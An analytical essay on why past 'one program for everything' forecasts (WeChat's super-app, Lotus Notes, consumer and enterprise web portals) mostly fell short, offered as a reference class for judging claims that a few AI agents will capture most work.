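# Why Western super-apps kept failing, and what that implies for AI assistants

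## What a super-app is, and how WeChat became one

A super-app is an app that offers many unrelated services, including some that other companies build. The best-known example is WeChat, which the Chinese internet company Tencent released in 2011 as a messaging app. People in China now also use it to pay in shops, hail taxis, book doctors and deal with government offices. Companies in the United States have tried and failed to build an equivalent.

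For more than thirty years, analysts and companies have forecast that one program would take over most of what people do at work or online. They said this about shared office software in the 1990s, web portals around 2000, and later company workspaces, voice assistants and consumer super-apps. Now they say it about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, often in other software. It is too early to check the forecast about agents, but the earlier ones have had time to come true or fail, so their record is some guide to the new one. WeChat is the natural place to start because it came closest to fulfilling the forecast.

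### A day's use

*When One App Rules Them All* (Chan, 2015) lists WeChat's features for Western readers. Connie Chan worked at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in some of the same start-ups as Tencent, and the piece is openly admiring, but its examples are concrete. In 2015, someone in a large Chinese city could use WeChat to read messages from family on waking, hail a taxi, and pay at a 7-Eleven by holding out a barcode for the cashier to scan. They could also see how many people were waiting at a nearby restaurant and take a number without walking over. The same app handled water bills, bank statements, cinema tickets and doctor's appointments. One kindergarten in Chengdu used it to post a photograph of whoever had collected each child that day.

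Other companies supplied many of these services. Chan noted that people would say they used WeChat to hail a taxi, when a separate company, Dididache, provided the ride. The doctor's appointment came from a booking service whose web pages opened inside WeChat so smoothly that a patient might never notice they were using another company's service.

A scholar of Chinese digital media writes in The Conversation that a visitor to China can fill in customs forms, pay for a hotel room and order food using only WeChat, but also finds the app rather dull. Users reach its services by swiping down to a hidden panel or scanning a QR code on a table or shop counter. The plainness is deliberate. Allen Zhang, who led WeChat's development, has said that one aim is to "get users out of the app as fast as possible", on the theory that people are more willing to return to an app that takes little of their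 time.

### How a mini-program works

Most of the outside services are now mini-programs, small apps that run inside a super-app and share its sign-in and payment. *SoK* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of super-app security, places them somewhere between an ordinary phone app and a web page. Developers write them in much the same languages as web pages, but submit them to WeChat as finished packages.

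| | Phone app | Web page | Mini-program |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the code arrives | The user installs a package | The browser fetches it from a web server | WeChat downloads a small package when the user first opens it |
| Who reviews it first | The app store | Nobody | WeChat |
| Account | Not needed to open apps | Not needed to browse | The user must have a WeChat account |
| Use without a connection | Extensive | Usually little | Limited |

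Users don't have to install a mini-program themselves because WeChat downloads and runs it in the seconds after they tap on it. WeChat's developer documentation, *Weixin Mini Program Introduction to Startup Process* (Weixin is the app's Chinese name), describes the steps. WeChat starts the engine that will run the code, often having loaded part of the engine in advance. It fetches the mini-program's name, version and permissions from its own servers, then downloads the code, checks it and stores a copy on the phone. Then it runs the code and draws the first page. A single package is limited to two megabytes, which keeps the wait short. On later visits WeChat uses the stored copy, and if the developer has released a new version, it downloads only the parts that changed.

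Users can sign in to a mini-program without typing. WeChat's *Mini Program login* explains that the mini-program gets a single-use temporary code from WeChat and passes it to the developer's server, which exchanges it with WeChat for an identifier for that user. The server can then recognise the same person on every later visit. Tencent Cloud's *Mini Program Login Practical Tutorial* explains that WeChat offers this because each outside service might otherwise run its own account system, and users would have to log in to every one.

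Payment works in a similar way. The merchant places an order with WeChat Pay and receives an order number. According to WeChat Pay's *Mini Program Calls Payment*, the merchant then signs the order number with a private cryptographic key, and the mini-program submits it to start the payment. The payments company Adyen says the shopper sees a WeChat screen with the amount in yuan, a "Pay Now" button, a choice of payment source, and a confirmation. The shopper never gives the merchant a card number.

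All of this gives Tencent a strong position over the companies that build on WeChat. Individuals, businesses, government bodies and media outlets can all register a mini-program, but under WeChat's *Description of product positioning and functions*, WeChat reviews the code before release and only verified organisations may take payments. Individual developers cannot get verified. Users can open mini-programs only through WeChat. Yang and colleagues compare this arrangement to an operating system, which seems fair because Tencent controls the accounts, the store, the payment button and the rules.

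Others have copied the model. Alipay, the payment app that is WeChat's main rival in China, uses nearly the same download-and-store procedure, according to its *Mini Program Operation Mechanism*. Yang and colleagues count more than 20 platforms that took up the idea, among them Kakao in South Korea, Rakuten in Japan and Zalo in Vietnam. Some payment apps in Africa run the framework of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company behind Alipay. Yang and colleagues use the term "super-app" more strictly than the press, which often applies it to any app with many features. They leave out Grab, a Southeast Asian company that calls its app a super-app, because it had mostly added services of its own and had yet to open fully to outside developers. Only 15 of the platforms they examined both accepted outside developers and exclusively hosted and reviewed the resulting code.

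### From messaging to mini-programs

When Tencent launched WeChat, it already owned QQ, the most popular messaging service in China. QQ had begun on desktop computers and expanded to basic mobile phones in 2003 and smartphones in 2008. Chan recounts that Tencent gave the job of building a better smartphone app to a new group of employees instead of the QQ team, and that the new group designed for the phone from the start.

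*WeChat*, a student case study on a Harvard site, attributes much of the app's success to its sign-up process, because rivals required a new account while WeChat accepted accounts from QQ, the older app, which millions of people already had. WeChat then added "official accounts", through which a bank, a hospital or a celebrity could offer services as well as send messages. By 2015 there were more than ten million of them, many working much like small apps. People were therefore used to using other companies' services inside WeChat before mini-programs were introduced.

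WeChat added payments in 2013, but they did not catch on at first. That changed in 2014 with red packets, a digital version of the Chinese custom of giving cash in red envelopes. A user could send money to a group chat and limit it to the first few people who tapped. People now had a reason to set up payment, so they could receive and spend the money.

Tencent also spent heavily to speed this up. It subsidised parts of the payment system and offered free and discounted taxi rides. In one day around the 2015 Chinese New Year, its advertisers gave away 500 million yuan, about 81 million dollars, in red packets. Later that year, Cendrowski (2015) reported in *Tencent Q3 Earnings* that the payments business was reducing the company's profits. At the time, about one active user in five had set up payment. A company without Tencent's other income, much of it from games, would have struggled to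 sustain this spending.

WeChat launched mini-programs in January 2017, according to *Utilizing Large Language Models to Detect Privacy Leaks in Mini-App Code* (2024). By late 2023 there were 3.5 million of them, with over 600 million daily users and 2.7 trillion yuan in transactions, according to Tencent figures cited by Yang and colleagues.

WeChat had 549 million monthly users in early 2015 and 963 million in mid-2017. Tencent reported 1,418 million at the end of 2025 and 1,449 million at 30 September 2026, 2% more than a year earlier, in its third-quarter results, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). Such slow growth suggests that WeChat has few new people left to sign up. Although WeChat is the most successful super-app, Tencent has not put everything into it. QQ still has 533 million monthly users on mobile devices, and in the same results Tencent announced TenPayGo, a separate payment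 app for foreign visitors to China.

### The conditions usually credited

Explanations of WeChat's success emphasize conditions in China at the time. *Super Apps in Asia, “Everything App” in the US?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article from the business school, gives the fullest list: few people had payment cards, users came online by phone, foreign rivals were blocked, early regulation was loose, and the culture was more open to large all-purpose companies. The article offers very little data for these reasons, and some are more convincing than others.

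The argument about payment cards is that Western shoppers already had credit and debit cards, while many people in China had no access to banking, so a phone wallet filled a gap. But Chan and Matthew Fulco, writing for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing, both describe a payment system in which users linked a bank or credit card to their WeChat account, which someone with no bank account could not have done. It may still be true that people had bank cards but few convenient places to use them, which would fit how quickly shops adopted QR codes. INSEAD Knowledge does not make that weaker argument or give figures for it.

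Tencent designed WeChat for the phone, while the big American companies began with single services on personal computers and carried them over. Chan puts great weight on this difference, describing a whole country that skipped the PC era. Yet the QQ accounts that made joining WeChat so easy came from a service that began on the desktop. WeChat's phone-first design is documented, but the claims that its users were also phone-first and that this mattered more than QQ's head start are assertions.

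Blocking is the best documented of the conditions. The Chinese authorities shut out American platforms, KakaoTalk and the Japanese messaging app LINE. It is harder to say how much this helped WeChat. The Harvard student credits the block, but also lists WhatsApp, Viber and LINE among the competitors WeChat faced when it launched in 2011. A ban on foreign apps also cannot explain why WeChat beat Miliao, a Chinese rival, or why super-apps of a sort grew up in South Korea and Japan, which do not keep American apps out. The block probably made WeChat's lead easier to hold.

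INSEAD Knowledge reports that WeChat Pay and Alipay invested the money customers left in their digital wallets, and helped arrange loans between individuals under little supervision. Chinese regulators have since cracked down on both practices, on anti-competitive behaviour and on the handling of personal data. WeChat's monthly user count has kept rising since the crackdown began, which suggests that it didn't depend on lax rules to keep its users. Lax rules could plausibly have helped it grow in the first place, but none of these accounts includes a measurement of their effect.

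Culture is the weakest explanation. INSEAD Knowledge cites surveys by KPMG, Bain and the World Bank in which Asian consumers were more willing than Americans to adopt new digital technology. It also cites a 2022 survey in which 72% of American respondents said they would be interested in a super-app. Either Americans are not so different or such survey answers predict little, and both possibilities weaken the cultural argument. The red packet is much better cultural evidence, because the feature matched a specific custom and use of the payment system rose soon after.

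The closest thing to a test is Tencent's attempt to take WeChat abroad in 2012, which failed. Most countries already had a leading chat app, and people had no reason to join a service where they knew nobody. The foreign version also offered much less. As late as mid-2016, Americans could not order food or book a car through it, and a search for stickers about Brazil's carnival found nothing. Because almost everything differed between China and the foreign markets, the failure can't be traced to a single cause. It does show that good software and a rich owner were not enough, and it suggests that arriving before a rival has the users matters a great deal.

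### Terms, and how to keep score

What economists call a network effect stopped WeChat abroad. A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful as more people use it. Chat apps have one, and so do payment systems, because shops and shoppers each prefer the systems the other uses. Bundling means selling several products together for one price, as with a suite of office programs. Multi-homing means using two or more competing products at the same time, like a shopper in Shanghai with both WeChat and Alipay on one phone. When multi-homing is easy, a network effect protects a product from competitors less than it appears to.

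Consolidation means that tasks people did in many separate products move into one, while concentration means that a few companies hold most of one market. If one firm ran nearly all taxi-hailing in a country and another ran nearly all food delivery, each in its own app, both markets would be concentrated but nothing would have consolidated. WeChat is mainly a case of consolidation, because people could chat, hail taxis and pay water bills in one app while separate companies still provided the taxis and water.

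The current claim, made mostly by AI companies and investors, is that a few AI agents will capture most work. People would give their tasks to one of these agents instead of opening many programs, and the few companies that own the agents would take most of the business. This combines two predictions, that tasks will consolidate in one agent and that business will concentrate in a few companies, and either could happen without the other.

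One way to judge such a claim is to look at how similar claims turned out. The past cases used for comparison are called the reference class, and the base rate is the share of them in which the outcome occurred. If ten comparable platforms had promised to unify some activity and two had done it, the base rate would be 20%. The number depends heavily on which cases are included and what counts as success, so it is best to set the rules for both before looking at the cases.

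Catherine Thorbecke argued in her *Straits Times* column *Can WeChat become China’s killer AI app?* (2026) that WeChat could be the ideal home for AI agents, just as Tencent began testing an AI assistant called Xiaowei inside it. Stanciuc (2026), in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout*, reported that Tencent was aiming for a full public release in the third quarter. Tencent missed that target. Its November results described a test that was still limited, though it had been widened and Xiaowei had closer ties to mini-programs. Thorbecke's broader claim has no date and is still pending, though Tencent believes that WorkBuddy, which it lists as a separate product from Xiaowei, is now the largest AI app in China by volume of text processed.

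The test for platforms is harder. A platform succeeds if it takes more than half of the activity it promised to unify and stays above half for ten years. A younger platform gets a provisional score based on its current position. The ten-year period is a convention, but a shorter one would count platforms that only launched well as successes, and ten years is usually long enough for a rich competitor or a new kind of device to appear.

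WeChat does well by this standard, though the evidence is thinner for everyday services than for messaging. By 2017 about 85% of people in China who used messaging apps used WeChat, according to the Harvard student's figures, and its user count has grown by half since then, so in messaging it is within about a year of a full success. In services, more than 600 million people a day opened mini-programs in 2023, but that figure does not measure the share of taxi rides, restaurant orders or shop payments that went through WeChat, and Alipay remains a strong rival in payments. WeChat is therefore a provisional success in services, and mini-programs will not be ten years old until January 2027.

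## Lotus Notes and the forecast of shared office software

More than twenty years before WeChat, the American company Lotus Development released Lotus Notes, a program meant to hold a company's messages, records and shared work. Lotus was known for 1-2-3, a best-selling spreadsheet of the 1980s, and many people expected Notes to change offices as much as the spreadsheet had. Notes became the best-known example of groupware, or software for shared work. Analysts made forecasts about its future, with dates and numbers that can now be checked.

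### What Notes did

IBM's *The History of Notes and Domino* (2005) traces Lotus Notes to PLATO Notes, which ran on a shared computer system at the University of Illinois. Ray Ozzie had used that system as a student to trade messages and join discussions, and he wanted something similar for office PCs. Lotus paid his start-up, Iris Associates, to build it and released the program in December 1989. At first, customers had to buy at least 200 seats, for $62,000, according to CRN's *Happy Birthday, Notes*.

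The basic unit in Notes was a database of documents, such as memos, client records or questions from colleagues. Each office could keep its own copy of a database on a local server. The servers contacted one another at set times and passed on any changes, which was called replication. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lotus 'Notes' Leaves Microsoft in the Dust* explained in 1993 that a company with 20 branches could update every copy once a day or every few hours, so it did not need a permanent phone link to a central database. A salesperson could copy a database to a laptop, work on it in a hotel and send the changes back later. If two people had changed the same document, Notes prompted them to choose one version or keep both.

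A Fortune article of December 1994, which Newman reprinted in *One of my favourite articles ever* (2015), gives a good example of what Notes databases were for. A New York insurance broker at Johnson & Higgins posted a message in one to ask whether any insurer covered data-entry mistakes. By the next day, colleagues in Hartford, Houston and Philadelphia had suggested some insurers. Two of these colleagues were strangers to the broker. With e-mail, the broker would have had to guess whom to ask or write to all 2,700 brokers in the firm.

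Customers and outside firms also built applications on top of Notes, as outside companies now do on WeChat, though Lotus did not have to review the applications. *Groupware Goes Boom* (Kirkpatrick, 1993) described how Bankers Trust replaced the manila folders in which it tracked client queries with Notes databases and another company's workflow software. Queries had typically taken three to five days to answer. The bank now guaranteed an answer within three days and often answered in one, and one office cut its staff from 13 to nine. Lotus estimated that for every dollar customers paid for Notes, they spent another three on consultants, training and extra software.

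Notes also included e-mail, which was the main attraction for some companies. Schrage (1995), in *What's Good for the Groupware*, observed that many buyers had changed how they shared information, while others used Notes as slightly better e-mail.

### The forecasts and the user numbers

Forecasts for groupware began before much of it was on sale. Richman (1987), in *Software Catches the Team Spirit*, reported on prototypes in research laboratories and quoted a business professor who thought such software might rank among "the most important contributions to management effectiveness in business history". Lotus and Microsoft both told Richman they were about three years from a product. Lotus met that estimate with Notes, but Microsoft's competing mail and groupware product, Exchange, was still unfinished at the end of 1994.

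By then Notes was selling fast. Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, had wrongly predicted in early 1993 that products built like Notes would not exist a year later. In October 1993 the research firm WorkGroup Technologies forecast a million seats within six months. Notes reached about that number by December 1994, so the forecast was probably some months early. The Fortune article quoted an analyst who believed use of Notes was "about to explode". It also put the potential market at all 68 million PCs then on networks.

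IBM bought Lotus in June 1995 for $3.5 billion, then the largest software deal ever. The Independent reported that IBM's chairman, Louis Gerstner, hoped to make Notes a standard for the whole industry. Schrage thought that IBM, having failed to displace Microsoft's operating system on PCs, was now trying to supply an operating system for organisations.

The most detailed forecast came nine months later, in INPUT's *IBM's Repositioning of Notes for the Internet* (1996). INPUT, a market research firm, counted 4.4 million Notes users in 1995 and expected 40 million by 2000. IBM and Lotus claimed only 3.3 million but hoped to more than double the number every year, which INPUT calculated would bring it to over 55 million by the end of the decade.

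| Date | Size of Notes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 1993 | Over 500,000 copies at more than 2,500 companies | Kirkpatrick |
| December 1994 | About 1 million PCs at some 4,000 companies | Fortune, reprinted by Newman |
| 1995 | 3.3 million (IBM and Lotus) or 4.4 million (INPUT) | INPUT |
| Under IBM, year not given | 125 million users | Computer History Museum's *Ozzie, Ray oral history* |

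Notes therefore passed both forecasts at some point, though not necessarily by 2000. INPUT also predicted that Notes would lead its market for only about two more years, after which no single company would dominate. The number of office workers on networks was growing so quickly that a product could gain tens of millions of users and still lose its lead.

The early figures are also a poor measure of use because they mostly count copies sold. A company could buy a copy for every employee long before most of them used it for anything but e-mail.

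### Grudin's shared calendar

The best-known explanation for that gap is older than Notes itself. Jonathan Grudin, then at a research consortium in Texas, argued that software for groups kept disappointing its buyers for a reason that had little to do with its quality. Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, began with the automatic meeting scheduler. (CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work.)

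A manager listed the people who should attend a meeting, and the scheduling program checked their electronic calendars, found a time when everyone was free and notified them. This worked only if everyone kept their calendar up to date. Grudin drew on studies by Susan Ehrlich, who had found that the people who did so were mostly managers whose secretaries did it for them. Their subordinates had little use for an electronic calendar and left it empty, so the program treated them as always free and booked meetings over their other commitments. It worked little better for meetings between managers, who did not regard an empty slot as available and could reject the system after one unwelcome booking.

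With shared calendars, the manager who called the meeting benefited, while the subordinates had the extra work of keeping calendars they did not need. A word processor is useful to one person whatever colleagues choose, but a shared calendar is close to useless if half the staff don't use it. Grudin argued that companies will retrain or move people to make an expensive central system work, but won't reorganise jobs around each small application. E-mail doesn't have this problem because nearly everyone both sends and receives it, so they share the effort and the benefit about equally.

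In Grudin's view, companies kept building shared office software because the managers who approved it pictured themselves using it and overlooked the work it would demand of others. Testing rarely corrected this mistake, because an hour in a laboratory can show how one person uses a spreadsheet, but a group's habits and politics take weeks to emerge. In one company, an employee who logged a problem in a project-tracking system began receiving automatic requests for progress reports to the chief executive, so staff stopped logging problems. When the system alerted an administrator that they weren't using it, they wrote small programs that opened files and changed the dates to make it look as if they were.

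Shared calendars are now routine in large offices, which is a difficulty for Grudin's argument. He did leave room for this, since he recommended cutting the extra work and giving every user some direct benefit. Putting the calendar in the same program as e-mail, which people already opened all day, probably did both. Grudin's argument is more convincing as an explanation of slow, uneven adoption than as a prediction that group software must fail.

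### Notes in a consulting firm

In *Learning from Notes* (1992), Wanda Orlikowski of MIT's Sloan School of Management studied what happened when a large consulting firm, which she called Alpha, installed Notes. The firm had bought the software for all its consultants and support staff. Between February and June 1991, she followed the installation in one office. She conducted 91 interviews of about an hour each, read office documents, and sat in on meetings and training classes.

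Alpha's head of technology wanted to "blast Notes through our organization" without pilot projects, believing that people would find uses for it themselves. Many employees had no idea what it was, and one asked whether it was a new version of 1-2-3. The training, up to four hours in a classroom or a videotape and workbook, covered the basic functions but not how a group might use them.

The firm's incentives were a bigger obstacle. Alpha judged its consultants largely by the hours they billed to clients, and they saw no client they could bill for time spent learning Notes. Several said they would not give up their own evenings for it. The promotion system also discouraged sharing. Below the top rank, consultants competed for a few promotions a year under an "up or out" system, and they advanced by knowing things their colleagues did not. One explained that putting this knowledge into a Notes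 database would mean losing power. Others worried that a colleague in another city might rely on something they had written that turned out to be wrong.

Two groups behaved differently. The principals, who had already reached the top rank, were more willing to think about the good of the firm. The technical support staff, who faced neither billable hours nor "up or out", did use Notes to share solutions to problems. This contrast inside one firm is the strongest part of the study, because both groups had the same software. The study's weakness is that it covered only the first months of use, and Orlikowski warned that habits might change.

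Orlikowski's later paper *Evolving with Notes* examined another organisation's customer support department, which had installed Notes successfully two years earlier and had since changed how it divided work and used what its staff knew. Some companies also changed their incentives, and by 1994 Johnson & Higgins and Andersen Consulting were assessing employees partly on how well they shared information over Notes. Notes could evidently work as intended, but buyers had to put in a good deal of work themselves.

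### How the web and Microsoft took over its tasks

Web browsers began to spread just as Notes sales took off. A company could put web pages on an internal network, or intranet, and staff could read them with a browser on almost any computer. Schrage argued in June 1995 that an innovative company could get most of the value of Notes this way, far more cheaply. INPUT agreed that the web would eventually replace Notes in many organisations. It pointed out that a web server closed the connection after sending each page, so it could serve many more people than a Notes server, which then handled 100 to 150. The web was still much worse at synchronising databases and controlling who could see what, so INPUT expected large companies to move slowly.

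By late 1995 analysts were calling Notes dead. Lotus responded by cutting the price from $155 to under $70 and announcing Domino, an add-on that connected Notes to the web. According to strategy+business' *Post-Merger Integration*, sales began to grow immediately, and three years after the takeover the deal had met or exceeded nearly all its targets. But the Dutch trade publication Computable reported that Lotus had taken two years to make Notes suitable for the internet and had lost ground to Microsoft in the meantime.

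Microsoft beat Notes with a narrower product, Exchange. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive who worked on the company's response, recalls in Hardcore Software's *Competing with Lotus Notes* that Microsoft struggled to understand Notes because its parts corresponded to seven different Microsoft divisions. Microsoft never built a true equivalent. But large organisations urgently wanted e-mail they could manage for hundreds of thousands of people, and Exchange offered that, with Outlook as the program on each desk. Microsoft's sales force presented Exchange as part of a larger purchase that included Windows servers for files and networks. Many customers preferred this to putting what Sinofsky calls a development tool on every desktop.

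A former manager of the Notes business, commenting on Sinofsky's account, put more weight on bundling. Customers already had to buy Windows licences and Office, so Exchange looked free. The two explanations are compatible, and neither depends on Microsoft having better groupware. The manager also noted that Microsoft never displaced the applications customers had built on Notes, and that more than 10,000 companies still used it in 2022.

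IBM had stopped trying to make Notes a standard by then. In 2018 it sold what was left of Lotus to HCL, an Indian technology company, for $1.8 billion, according to the blog post *Why IBM bought Lotus*. The deal also included IBM software unrelated to Lotus, so Notes itself was worth less than that.

### The score

The result depends partly on what Notes promised to unify. An internal Microsoft e-mail published by Techrights described Lotus's goal as an environment that users "live in without ever needing to leave". That is a rival's description, but it fits IBM's hopes for a standard. In late 1994, Notes was on about 1.5% of networked PCs. It later grew enormously, but seat counts do not show that it ever carried more than half of all office work on networked PCs.

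Groupware is a fairer, narrower measure. Notes was clearly the leading groupware product in early 1996, but it was only six years old, and INPUT expected its lead to last about two more years. Microsoft later won corporate e-mail, the part of Notes that most people used. Notes therefore fails the ten-year test even by this measure, and is best recorded as a temporary, partial success.

Groupware as a category did much better. Smith argues in *What's A Workgroup?* (2024) that groupware's functions became so common that people no longer think about them. Most of the tasks moved onto networked computers, as forecasters in 1987 expected, but they were spread across e-mail programs, intranets and, later, workspaces such as Microsoft Teams.

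## Web portals for consumers and for companies, 1998 to 2007

The web browsers that weakened Lotus Notes also produced the next candidates for a single place to do everything. These were portals, web pages meant to be the starting point for whatever a person or an employee needed. *PC Magazine* reviewed twelve of them in September 1998, according to MacManus's *Portals in 1998*. Yahoo, Excite, AOL, Microsoft's MSN and others were competing to be the first page consumers saw when they went online. In November, two analysts at the investment bank Merrill Lynch forecast that companies would soon buy portals for their own staff, in a market worth billions of dollars a year.

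### The race to be the first page

Excite was a search engine that also offered free e-mail, chat rooms, share prices, weather and film listings, which users could arrange on a page of their own. George Bell, its chief executive, told *Wired* that Excite was in a "land grab" to become people's starting point on the web. It had 20 million visitors a month at the time. Netscape, best known for its browser, ran a very similar portal called Netcenter, for which Excite supplied the search and much of the content.

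Portals wanted more visitors so they could show more advertising. Marketers assumed that someone looking for financial websites was a perfect target for a credit card banner, according to strategy+business. Companies could also pay for a prominent place in the search results. Registration let portals choose ads to suit each user, so they encouraged people to register.

A portal was useful as a starting point because it sent people elsewhere, but it earned money only while they stayed. Excite therefore wanted to be "sticky", and Bell talked of one day having Mick Jagger in its chat rooms during a Rolling Stones tour. WeChat's Allen Zhang, by contrast, later tried to get users out of the app quickly. Bell eventually decided that Excite, Lycos and even Yahoo had been wrong to think they could be a shopping mall for everything people did online, funded by advertising.

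### Much of the money, little of the traffic

The research firm Forrester estimated that the nine largest portals had 15% of internet traffic in 1998. According to E-Commerce Times' *Are Portals Losing Their Luster?*, the firm expected their share to peak at 20% by 2003, so it was sceptical of portals at the height of the excitement about them.

Advertising was much less evenly spread than traffic. Forrester's *The Portal Race Is Over* estimated that AOL, Yahoo and MSN had 45% of all internet advertising but only 15% of traffic, so people still did most things online elsewhere.

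These shares are rough. Computable reported an earlier Forrester estimate that the ten largest portals received 55% of web advertising in 1998, or $520 million, which implies a total market of about $945 million. IAB (2005), the online advertising trade body, put the American market alone at $1.92 billion in 1998. But the gap between the portals' share of advertising revenue and their share of traffic is so wide that better figures would probably still show it.

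Forrester did not expect advertisers to go on paying so much. It had calculated that a company spending $12.5 million on a deal with AOL paid about $452 for each new customer, against about $200 through conventional media. MotherNature.com, an online shop, turned down a $5 million AOL deal, bought radio and print ads instead, and saw its traffic rise fivefold. After interviewing 50 retailers, Forrester predicted that by 2004, 57% of online advertising money would go to "vertical" sites, which cover one subject such as sport or gardening, and to affiliate networks, whose member sites earn a commission for sending buyers to a shop. It expected the share going to middling portals such as Excite and Lycos to fall from 5% in 1999 to less than 1%.

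For 2004, Jupiter Research gave AOL, MSN and Yahoo 38% of advertising, or 49% with Google, according to ClickZ's *The Portal Myth*. eMarketer gave the same four companies 47.8%, according to Chief Marketer's *Big Four Portals Dominating Online Ad Spend*. Either figure leaves about half the market for all other websites, so 57% for vertical sites and affiliates was somewhat too high.

Forrester was more wrong about the direction of the change. It was right that retailers wanted to pay for results, but wrong that only vertical sites and affiliates could offer this. Search engines also let an advertiser buy a link beside the results for a particular word and pay only when somebody clicked on it. By 2004, search brought in 40% of American online advertising revenue, according to the IAB. The four big companies increased their share to 57.4% in 2006, and Google alone had 25%.

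In 2004, no single portal dominated online advertising, but a small group of companies collected most of the revenue. Jupiter argued that the market was not concentrated, based on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share and reaches 10,000 when one company has everything. Online advertising scored 650, compared with 2,200 for beer and 9,000 for desktop operating systems. IAB found that the ten largest sellers took 71% of revenue in the last quarter of 2004.

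### Excite, Go.com, AOL and Yahoo

American online advertising fell from $8.1 billion in 2000 to $6.0 billion in 2002, and portals with no other large source of income were very vulnerable. @Home, which sold internet access over cable television lines, had agreed to buy Excite in January 1999, for $7.8 billion according to Streaming Media's *Life After Excite@Home* or $6.7 billion according to China Daily's *Excite@home to file for bankruptcy* (2001). The combined company had about three million subscribers at the start of 2001, but Next TV's *@Home's Time Has Finally Passed* called its falling advertising and media revenue, mostly on the portal side, the "mortal blow". The company filed for bankruptcy that September and sold the portal to a rival, iWon, for $10 million.

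Disney gave its portal even less time. According to D23's *GO Network*, Disney and the search company Infoseek launched the GO Network in January 1999, with the usual news, e-mail, chat, share prices and weather. CBS News' *Go.com Is Gone* (2001) reported that the Disney division that ran it lost money every quarter. Go.com relaunched as an entertainment and leisure site in the autumn of 2000. Forrester had advised Excite and Lycos to follow Go.com's lead and specialise, but Disney announced the site's closure in January 2001, with 400 layoffs.

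Weak advertising was only part of Go.com's trouble. eWeek's *Go Gone* (2001) also blamed an identity crisis and the lack of an offline partner like those of ABCNews.com and ESPN.com. Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, said in *Go.com…Gone* that Disney might not want a portal if it became only a search engine and a directory. Two years later, search was the largest kind of online advertising.

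AOL came closest to what the portals had hoped for. It also sold internet access, so its subscribers started there by default. In March 2001, after AOL merged with the media company Time Warner, the combined group had 32% of all the minutes Americans spent online, according to ClickZ's *Internet Playing Field Tilts Further Toward Big Names*. Microsoft had 7.5% and Yahoo 7.2%. This looks like consolidation, and the article presented it as proof that a few companies could dominate the internet after all.

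But two-thirds of AOL Time Warner's minutes were spent on e-mail, instant messaging and similar services. Everything else it offered, including all of Time Warner's sites, made up about 11% of Americans' time online. The three companies' combined share of online time also fell, from almost 47% in 2001 to 36% in Jupiter's 2004 count, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same sites. More than 60% of the time people spent on portals in 2004 was still for communication. Similarly, many companies had bought Lotus Notes for shared work but used it mainly for e-mail.

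AOL switched from subscriptions to advertising in 2006, according to MediaPost's *Big Four Portals Grab Bulk Of Ad Dollars*. The telephone company Verizon bought it for $4.4 billion in 2015, according to MPR News' *The big internet brands of the '90s* (2016). In 2021, Verizon agreed to sell AOL and Yahoo together to the private equity firm Apollo for $5 billion, as Fortune (2021) reported. Bending Spoons, an Italian company that buys and reworks ageing digital products, then bought AOL for roughly $1.5 billion, according to TheWrap's *AOL to Be Acquired by Italian Tech Company Bending Spoons*.

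Yahoo is the surviving portal, and its home page is still among the most visited in the world. It also runs an AI answer engine called Scout, which had produced more than three billion answers by November 2026, according to *Yahoo Launches Pivot Search, Yahoo Scout App & More* (Schwartz, 2026). A portal could evidently last for decades as a popular website without becoming the place where everyone starts online.

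### How people found their way instead

The best figures on where visits began come from WebSideStory, a company that measured traffic for 125,000 websites. *Search Guiding More Web Activity* (2003) compared one day in March 2003 with a day a year earlier:

| How visitors arrived at a site | March 2002 | March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 50.1% | 65.5% |
| From a link on another website | 42.6% | 21.0% |
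| From a search engine | 7.2% | 13.5% |

People increasingly knew which site they wanted and went straight to it, and they searched when they didn't. The share of visits that came from links halved in a year, and that share presumably included visitors who clicked a headline on a portal's front page. The data cover only one day in each year, for sites that used one company's software, but WebSideStory checked other days and found the same trend.

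People still used the portals for search. Nielsen//NetRatings estimated that they spent 28 million hours searching on AOL, Yahoo and MSN combined, compared with 18.7 million on Google. They visited the portals to search, much as they did to check their e-mail, and then left.

Consumer portals clearly fail the ten-year test. Their highest share of online minutes was AOL's 32%, well short of half, and most of those minutes were spent on messages. Forrester's ceiling of 20% was much closer to the outcome than the portal operators' hopes were.

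### One page for the whole company

Merrill Lynch analysts Christopher Shilakes and Julie Tylman named their version the "enterprise information portal" in a report of 16 November 1998. Finkelstein's *The Emergence and Potential of Enterprise Information Portals (EIPs)* quotes the report as saying that it would give employees a "single gateway" to the information they needed for their work. Gerry Murray of the research firm IDC went further, arguing that e-mail, groupware and even critical business applications must be accessible through the portal, and that portal vendors would be "the Microsofts of the future".

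An employee opened the portal in a web browser, usually signed in once, and saw a page made up of panels, which the industry called portlets or gadgets. A small program behind each panel fetched data from one of the company's systems and turned it into a piece of a web page, and the portal put the pieces together. The Java Community Process's *JSR 168 Portlet Specification* gives the example of a car salesman whose page shows the cars in stock, e-mail, a used-car price guide, a calculator and a chat window to the loans department.

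Some panels could also change data in the systems behind them. destinationCRM's *Power to the Portal* describes one for booking time off. When an employee asks for two days, the panel sends the request to the manager. Once the manager approves it, the panel notifies the personnel department and updates the hours in the payroll system. The employee sees one small form, but someone had to connect it to several systems that were never designed to work together.

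### Why every panel cost money

Those connections accounted for most of a portal's cost. In KMWorld's *The need for portals*, consultants from the research firm Ovum estimated that a company would spend $150,000 to $300,000 to start. A full portal would cost more than $1 million over two years, mostly for combining data from different sources. The cost was almost the same for 50 employees as for 5,000, so a portal made financial sense only above about 700 users. KMWorld's *Delivering on the promise of enterprise portals* later confirmed that connecting a portal to a company's systems cost more than the portal software itself.

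The costs also recurred. Each vendor had its own rules for how panels worked, so a panel written for IBM's portal did not run on a rival's. Documentum, which sold document-management software, had to write and maintain a separate adapter for each portal it supported, and could not write one for some portals. A product manager at Sun, which sold its own portal, called the result a "maintenance support nightmare". At some companies, employees could wait weeks for technical staff to add a calendar to the page, according to IT World Canada.

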